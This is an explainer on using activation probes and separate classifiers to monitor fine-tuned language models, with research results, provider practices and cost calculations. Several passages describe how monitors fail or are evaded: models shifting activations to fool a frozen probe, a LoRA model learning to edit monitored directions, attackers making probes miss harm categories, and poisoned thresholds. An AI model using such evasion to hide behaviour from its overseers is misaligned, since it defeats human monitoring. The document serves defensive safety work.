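*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains probes on early pre-training checkpoints to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. One design only reads the model's hidden states, and it kept an AUROC of about 0.75 when the researchers moved it from training step 200,000 to the final checkpoint. A second design adds a LoRA adapter to the model's weights, and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The researchers argue that the adapter becomes obsolete as the weights it modifies change. An AUROC of 0.75 is too low for a safeguard, and predicting correct answers is a different task from detecting harm. But the comparison suggests that probes that only read activations are likely to last longer than probes that also modify the model's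 weights.

To train a probe on a base model, a provider needs the model's weights and must run the labelled prompts through it once. A company that trains its own models already has the weights. A company that hosts other developers' open models can use this method only when the developer has published the base version. A provider should also test the probe on prompts in the format it serves, because Tsatsos's experiments and Shire and Kim's base-model tests used plain text, without the markers that separate turns in a chat.

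### Using a probe to train the model

Some researchers use probes to train the model as well as to monitor it. They add the probe's score to the training loss, so the model learns to produce activations that score as harmless. A provider could do this before releasing a model. This training is also a severe test of whether that probe, or a new one, still works for monitoring afterwards.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes the most detailed experiments. The researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had little safety training. The other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had disabled by removing a direction from its activations. They trained the first probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model wrote new answers, and the researchers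 updated a LoRA adapter to lower

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β · KL

where z(h) is the probe's score for a token, with positive values indicating harm. The first term is zero only when every token scores −1 or below. The second measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight.

The researchers then compared three ways of treating the probe:

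- keep it frozen throughout
- train it a little further after every model update, starting from its current weights
- discard it after every update and train a new one

With the frozen probe, its part of the loss fell to zero, but both models went on answering harmful requests. Their scores stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates harmful answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully useful to the person asking). With the updated probes, the models became much less harmful, and the researchers could choose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original performance on general knowledge, maths and instruction following. Training a new probe each time worked about as well as updating the old one.

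A small example reproduces the frozen probe's failure. Suppose harmful tokens score 2 and have a loss of 3, while harmless tokens score −2 and have a loss of 0. The model can lower every score by 3 by moving all its activations in the same direction. Harmful tokens then score −1 and the loss is zero, but the model's answers needn't change. The activations in the experiment shifted in much the same way. Harmful and harmless ones stayed apart, but both groups moved until the harmful group was on the safe side of the old boundary.

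Refitting the probe removes this shortcut, because the new probe separates the groups wherever they now are. In the example, harmful tokens would score about 2 again. The researchers refit the probe on the same labelled answers each time, while the loss applies to the model's current answers. The model's surest way to lower the loss is therefore to write answers whose activations look like those of harmless answers, and in practice its answers did become less harmful. By the end, the direction of the updated probes had turned by as much as 90°.

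### Whether the property stays readable

Training against a monitor is controversial. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has called it "the most forbidden technique" because a model might learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it. The frozen-probe result is a mild version of this problem. To check whether the information had disappeared, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models and tested them on 250 harmful and 250 harmless answers. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for models trained against a single linear probe.

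| Probe used during training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Trained from scratch each time | 0.88 | 0.90 |

New probes detected harmfulness about as well as before in every case, including the one in which the frozen probe detected nothing. After the researchers also trained against groups of 16 non-linear probes, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.87. On other datasets, the largest drop was 0.06. When models were trained with newly fitted probes at each step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers.

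These AUROCs all come from new probes, which need labelled answers run through the finished model. A provider that trains against a probe can't keep using the original, frozen probe as a safeguard. A new threshold might make it usable again, because the groups stayed apart along its direction, but the researchers didn't test this.

The method also worked for honesty. Qwen3-14B contradicted its own stated beliefs less often under pressure, and its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probes. The score is based on 100 prompts, and the researchers apparently used the same prompts to choose the best checkpoint, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. New probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training.

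The changes in harmful behaviour were less clear-cut. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often misread the request as innocent or produced broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in an answer of this kind. A safeguard that uses the maximum score over all tokens might therefore block these harmless answers.

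In an earlier paper, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained models against toxicity probes using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The newer study cites their results as consistent with its own finding that new probes still work after training.

A LessWrong post, *grokking in multi probe dpo when the model learns something*, reports a less encouraging result from DPO training of Qwen3.6-27B guided by two probes. After training, the original probes had an AUROC of about 0.50. The AUROC of new probes rose from 0.472 to 0.528 over 200 training steps, which is still barely better than guessing. The post concludes that the model had learnt something in a direction the old probes couldn't detect, but the figures are more consistent with the new probes being unable to detect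 the property either. The figures also don't establish whether the training caused that.

Retraining a probe helps when fine-tuning has moved the information it detects as a side effect, but it may not stop a model that can change its activations when it needs to evade the probe. Shire and Kim cite an experiment in which a model with a rank-one LoRA adapter learnt to edit its activations along the monitored direction, which lowered the share of harmful cases a monitor caught. The model could still evade monitors that the researchers had retrained on its normal activations.

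### What refitting asks of a provider

Probe-guided training suits a provider that controls the whole training run, because it needs labelled answers, access to the gradients and a new probe fit after every step. In the harmfulness experiments, training took 50 steps, so the researchers had to run the 1,500 labelled answers through the changing model about 50 times, or 75,000 passes in total. That much computation is manageable once for a release but would add a lot to a small customer job.

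A provider could instead use a probe during the customer's fine-tuning job. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a probe guides how strongly training holds a model to its original safe behaviour. The probe reads the activations of a fixed reference model, so training on the customer's data can't change the activations it relies on. Using the reference model when serving requests would also keep the probe valid, but the provider would have to run both models on every prompt. If the reference model were the same size as the tuned one, this would take more compute than running most separate classifiers.

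The remaining option is to fit a new ordinary probe to each model after fine-tuning. Duan's results suggest that this usually restores almost all the lost AUROC. The provider can reuse labels from the original training set if they describe the prompts. If they describe the model's answers, the provider can still run the old labelled answers through the tuned model, as the probe-guided experiments did, but a customer's model may write quite different answers. Each new probe also needs its own threshold and a test on prompts that resemble the customer's traffic.

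## What probes and separate classifiers cost a fine-tuning service

A provider that serves many customers' adapters on one base model can check its probe on a new adapter with roughly the compute needed to serve half a million tokens. A separate classifier doesn't need this check, but it uses compute on every request, so the probe becomes cheaper once an adapter gets enough traffic. That can take about 2 million tokens if the check is automatic, or about a hundred times as many if an engineer spends half an hour on each adapter. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab all publish some information about their safeguards, but none says it runs probes on tuned weights.

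### What providers say about tuned models

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate and advice on illegal acts, before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples in any category fail. Its *Safety checks* guide also mentions checks on all the company's models, including fine-tuned ones. Neither guide mentions probes. OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new self-serve customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

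Google still offered Gemini tuning in July 2026. Customers choose the adapter's size and can add an automatic evaluation, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* doesn't mention a compulsory safety test. For Gemini in general, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information that customers can't turn off. Filters for other harms, such as hate speech, have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google ties the version of these optional filters to the model's version, which would be necessary if they were probes, but there are other possible reasons. Google hasn't said whether the misuse probes it deployed in Gemini run on customers' tuned versions.

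Amazon sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon may run classifiers on user inputs and model outputs, including those of models fine-tuned through Bedrock. Amazon apparently tests at least some tuned models, because it may bill a customer for a failed tuning job if automated tests find that the model's answers break the original developer's terms. The edition of the abuse detection document for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud no longer mentions fine-tuned models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* says that Amazon may also run classifiers on the inputs and outputs of Nova Forge models, which customers build from Amazon's own Nova models.

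Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a fine-tuning service for open-weight models. Its *Service Terms of Use* allows the company to monitor customers by automated or manual review but does not require it to. The company may let customers download their tuned weights. A customer who runs those weights elsewhere avoids every safeguard on the company's servers, including probes and classifiers.

These practices fit the list of current defences in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025): filtering the training data, evaluating the tuned model and moderating its use. Microsoft described the first two for its Azure service in 2025. The paper warns that an attacker's training data can look harmless, and that the resulting model can behave well in tests until it receives a trigger only the attacker knows. A provider that tests every model beforehand therefore still needs a safeguard that runs while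 customers use the model.

### Four ways to guard the adapters

Suppose a provider serves adapters on Llama-3.3-70B, which takes about 140 billion operations per token and 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. The provider has a linear probe that reads layer 31 of 80, and could instead use a separate classifier with 8 billion weights. The table compares these options with a setup that also runs each request through the untuned base model and applies the probe to that model's activations. The figures are estimates based on the models' sizes.

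| | Frozen probe on tuned weights | Probe checked or refitted for each adapter | Probe on a second pass through the base weights | Separate frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per token, as a share of serving | Almost none | Almost none, plus a check for each adapter | 39% | 11% |
| Extra memory | 33 kilobytes in total | Up to 33 kilobytes per adapter | A second cache for each conversation | 16 gigabytes in total, plus a cache |
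| Delay | Almost none | New adapters wait for the check | Part of a pass through the large model | A pass through a smaller model |
| What it reads | The tuned model's activations | The tuned model's activations | The base model's activations | Text |
| What a customer's tuning can change | The probe's ranking and alarm rate | The same, until the provider checks again | Only the answers it reads | Only the answers it reads |

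The frozen probe costs least, but the provider doesn't know its error rates on a new adapter. In Duan's benchmark, fine-tuning caused a large drop in AUROC in almost half of the tests. A check measures the error rates, at least on the prompts it uses. If the probe does badly, the provider can re-set the threshold or fit a new probe, and even 10,000 refitted linear probes would take up only about 330 megabytes. (An anchored probe with fresh anchors on every layer can need almost that much for a single customer.)

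The check also has to cover every kind of harm the provider cares about. In Shire and Kim's simulation, an attacker who controlled a model update made the probe miss one of three targeted categories of harm in three of five runs. A test with labelled harmful prompts from all three categories caught this. A customer who can only supply training examples has less control than this attacker, so the attack would probably be harder to carry out through a hosted service.

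A separate classifier needs the most extra memory for weights, but one copy can guard every adapter, as well as models unrelated to the base model. AWS, for example, offers Bedrock Guardrails for any foundation model, including other companies', and Tinker's terms allow customers to bring their own models. A provider would have to train a new probe for each of these models, but it could run its existing classifier on their text immediately.

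The classifier's weakness is text it can't decode, such as the encoded requests in Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues' tests. A probe on the base model's activations would probably have the same weakness, because the base model hasn't been trained on the encoding either.

The delay from a classifier depends on when the provider needs the result. A classifier can process the prompt while the served model starts generating its answer, but the provider may want to hold the answer back until the classifier has finished. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a strict version, in which the company may delay a suspected user's answer while it runs more checks. If the answer fails, the user sees none of it. Other checks run after the user has received the answer. Google Cloud runs safety classifiers on logged prompts and answers for some advanced models, which adds no delay but can't stop a harmful answer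 from reaching the user.

### A second pass through the base weights

A provider could use a second pass to keep a frozen probe without checking it on every adapter. It would run the prompt through the adapted weights, W + BA, to answer it, and through the original weights W alone to get the activations for the probe. The probe would then give each text the same score as before fine-tuning.

None of the studies described above tested this arrangement, so the figures here are calculated. The base model's pass can stop at the probe's layer, which is about 39% of a full pass for a probe at layer 31 of 80. A probe that reads every layer needs the full pass. The provider doesn't need another copy of the weights, because a server for many adapters already keeps the base weights W separate from the adapter's update BA. If the provider has merged a customer's adapter into the weights, it also needs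 a server that still holds the original model.

At 39%, the base pass takes about three and a half times as much compute as the 8-billion-weight classifier. Both depend only on the text, so the base pass would have to detect considerably more harm to justify the extra compute. A linear probe might not be the best use of that pass either, since Anthropic found that retraining a copy of the final layer gave better results than its early probes. A provider could do the same on the base model, but it would then need the full pass.

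The base pass makes more sense on a small sample of traffic. Running 1% of requests through the base weights adds about 0.4% to serving compute. For each sampled request, the provider can compare the probe's scores on the tuned and base models. The difference is exactly the w·Δh(x) that fine-tuning added. This would show, without labels, whether scores have shifted on the customer's real traffic, but not whether the original score was right.

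A provider could also put adapters only in the layers above the probe. The probe could then read untuned activations during the ordinary pass, with almost no extra computation. But the tuned models might be worse, and the probe would again be unable to use what the model learnt from tuning, such as an encoding.

### When a check costs less than a classifier

The following sum is an illustration. To check a probe on a new adapter, the provider runs 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens through the tuned model, which costs about as much compute as serving 0.5 million tokens. A separate classifier that costs a share c of serving compute has used the same amount after

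V = 500,000 / c

tokens of traffic. The probe's own compute is small enough to ignore.

The table gives V for three values of c. The last column converts V into exchanges of 19,930 tokens, the average length in Anthropic's 2025 sample of real traffic.

| Classifier's share of serving compute | Break-even traffic | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 million tokens | About 2,500 |
| 11.4% (8 billion weights guarding 70 billion) | 4.4 million tokens | About 220 |
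| 23.7% | 2.1 million tokens | About 106 |

Anthropic reported the highest figure for its first pair of classifiers. Its later system has an overhead of about 1%, but it screens traffic with a probe, and nobody has shown that the classifier in the first row would work as well. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, a classifier that used 2% of serving compute performed worse than the two better probes. A classifier that uses very little compute may therefore be worse at detection.

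The calculation also uses the same cost for every token. Generating a token usually costs more than reading one, and the check only reads, so the real break-even point probably comes somewhat earlier.

For a small tuning job, the check can still take more compute than the training. Training a LoRA adapter on a token takes roughly twice the compute of reading it, because the training signal has to pass back through the model. Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. With 500 examples of 500 tokens and three passes over the data, training takes about as much compute as serving 1.5 million tokens, and the check adds the equivalent of another 0.5 million. OpenAI suggests starting with 50 examples. A LoRA job of that size would take as much compute as serving 0.15 million tokens, less than a third of what the check takes.

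A thorough check can also be much larger than 1,000 short prompts. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes about ten times as many benign prompts as measuring a rate of 1% with the same relative precision. Long prompts require far more compute. The 812 harmless long prompts in Google's Gemini study contain about 730 million tokens, nearly 1,500 times the number in this example. If the provider ran them all on every adapter, even a classifier with 23.7% overhead would use less compute until the adapter had served about 3 billion tokens.

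### Labels, staff time and repeated tuning

The provider can reuse its labelled prompts for every adapter, but they may not suit a particular customer. It could also take benign prompts from the customer's training file, which it already has and which probably resembles the customer's traffic, but this would let the customer influence the threshold. If the provider uses 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, ten harmful ones with very high scores would raise the threshold to their level. When Shire and Kim simulated this, the probe flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts with the new threshold. A provider that uses a customer's prompts should therefore review them first, ideally with a separate classifier.

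A provider's promises to customers can also limit what it does with their data. Thinking Machines Lab says it won't use customers' content to develop or improve its technology, which would probably stop it from training a shared probe on their prompts. AWS says its abuse detection on Bedrock is fully automated, with no human access to inputs or outputs. Under that policy, staff couldn't label a customer's traffic.

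If people have to review the results, their time costs much more than the compute. Suppose that serving costs $1 per million tokens, the check costs 50 cents, and an engineer costs $100 an hour. Spending half an hour on each adapter adds $50. This raises the break-even point from 50 million to about 5 billion tokens for the 1% classifier, and from 2.1 million to about 213 million for the 23.7% classifier. These prices are invented, but at any realistic prices the provider would need to automate the check and have staff review only the adapters that fail it.

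Customers also usually tune a model more than once. OpenAI keeps a usable checkpoint from each of the last three passes over the training data and lets a customer start a new job from an already tuned model. If a customer runs four jobs and the provider checks three checkpoints from each, the checks use 6 million tokens instead of 0.5 million. The break-even points rise to 600 million tokens for the 1% classifier and about 25 million for the 23.7% classifier.

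Tinker makes this harder because customers can send test prompts to a model during tuning (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The weights keep changing, so a provider that wanted to check them before every test would have to check constantly. A separate classifier could read these prompts and the model's answers without any preparation.

A provider can avoid many of these checks by guarding each new checkpoint with a separate classifier at first, since most checkpoints probably get little traffic. Once the classifier has used as much compute on a checkpoint as a check would, the provider runs the check and switches to the probe. If the customer leaves before then, the provider never runs the check. This approach uses at most twice the compute the provider would have used if it had known the checkpoint's traffic in advance. For example, if the classifier uses 1% as much compute per token as the model and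 a check takes as much as 0.5 million tokens of traffic, the provider switches after 50 million tokens. By then, the classifier and the check have together used the equivalent of 1 million tokens.

When a provider replaces a base model, customers who move to the new one need new adapters. OpenAI, for instance, will shut down GPT-4.1 and its tuned versions on 14 January 2027. A provider that uses probes then has to train a new probe and check it on each new adapter, while a provider that uses a separate classifier could keep the same one.

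### False alarms and missed alarms in a cascade

In a cascade, a change in the probe's alarm rate also changes the provider's costs. Suppose the second stage uses half as much compute as serving the request. If the probe escalates 1% of requests, the second stage adds 0.01 × 50% = 0.5% to serving compute. If fine-tuning raises that share to 15%, the second stage adds 7.5%. A change of this size is possible, since one probe's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% when Mistral-7B became a chat model.

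The extra 7 percentage points use up 0.5 million tokens' worth of compute after about 7 million tokens of traffic, so a check that prevents the problem soon saves more compute than it uses. The affected customers send the second stage 15 times as many requests as the provider planned for, even though the increase averaged over all customers may look small. If one adapter in ten has this problem and all adapters get equal traffic, the second stage uses 1.2% of serving compute instead of 0.5%. If it can't keep up, other customers' requests may have to wait too.

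Failing open saves compute but misses more harmful requests. In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowers every score by 0.8. We also assume here that the second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests escalated | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Second-stage cost of these requests | 0.5% of serving compute | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests escalated | 75% | 45% |
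| Harmful requests caught by the cascade | 67.5% | 40.5% |

The provider saves less than half a percent of its serving compute, but the share of harmful requests it misses rises from about a third to almost 60%. Because its costs fall, monitoring spending would not reveal the problem.

The provider should therefore look for falls as well as rises in each adapter's escalation rate. It gets this figure without extra work, but a change can also come from the customer's traffic. An adapter for security engineers will probably escalate more requests than one that writes product descriptions, even if the probe works perfectly on both. Running stored benign prompts through the adapter, or a sample of the customer's requests through the base weights, would help the provider distinguish a change in traffic from a problem with the probe.

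### Keeping the separate classifier frozen

A separate classifier is independent of customers' fine-tuning only if the provider doesn't fine-tune the classifier too. A provider might do so to reduce false alarms on a medical customer's questions, for example. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues found in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) that training on harmless data can damage guard models, which are language models built to classify harmful text. They trained three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca and then gave each one 20 harmful prompts. They also tried a protected form of training that penalises changes to the activations along directions that separate harmful from benign prompts.

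| Guard model | Refusals before training | After ordinary training | After protected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion weights) | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard-3 (8 billion) | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The dramatic result for Granite Guardian came from a poor test. The researchers searched the models' outputs for words that indicate a refusal, whereas guard models normally give a verdict such as "unsafe". Even before training, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of how well it classifies. The rise in that rate from 5% to 15% is also a difference of only two prompts out of 20.

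The choice of training data matters too. Hossain and colleagues present their experiment as a simulation of adapting a guard model to a customer's field, such as medicine or law, but Alpaca consists of general instructions and answers. A classifier trained to answer questions could easily lose its ability to classify. Labelled medical prompts might do less harm. After training, Granite Guardian's activations for harmful and benign prompts were almost identical and all its outputs were ambiguous, which suggests that training broke the model more generally.

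A larger test on WildGuard is more convincing. Hossain and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded on prompts from four public collections of harmful requests, using LlamaGuard-3 as the judge. The success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary training and fell to 3.6% after protected training. Protected training may therefore make it safer to adapt a guard model, but the provider would have to test every adapted version, the kind of work it hoped to avoid by using a separate classifier.

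The same idea might help probes. A provider could add a penalty on (w·Δh(x))² to a customer's tuning job, which would limit how much training changes the probe's scores. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this, and it would make each job more expensive, because the provider would have to run a set of safety prompts through the model during training.

A provider that wants fewer false alarms for one customer can give that customer a different threshold without changing the classifier's weights. The provider still needs benign prompts that resemble the customer's traffic to choose the threshold, but the classifier's score for a given text stays the same no matter how often the customer tunes the served model. The provider can also improve the classifier when new attacks appear and test the new version once before using it for everyone.
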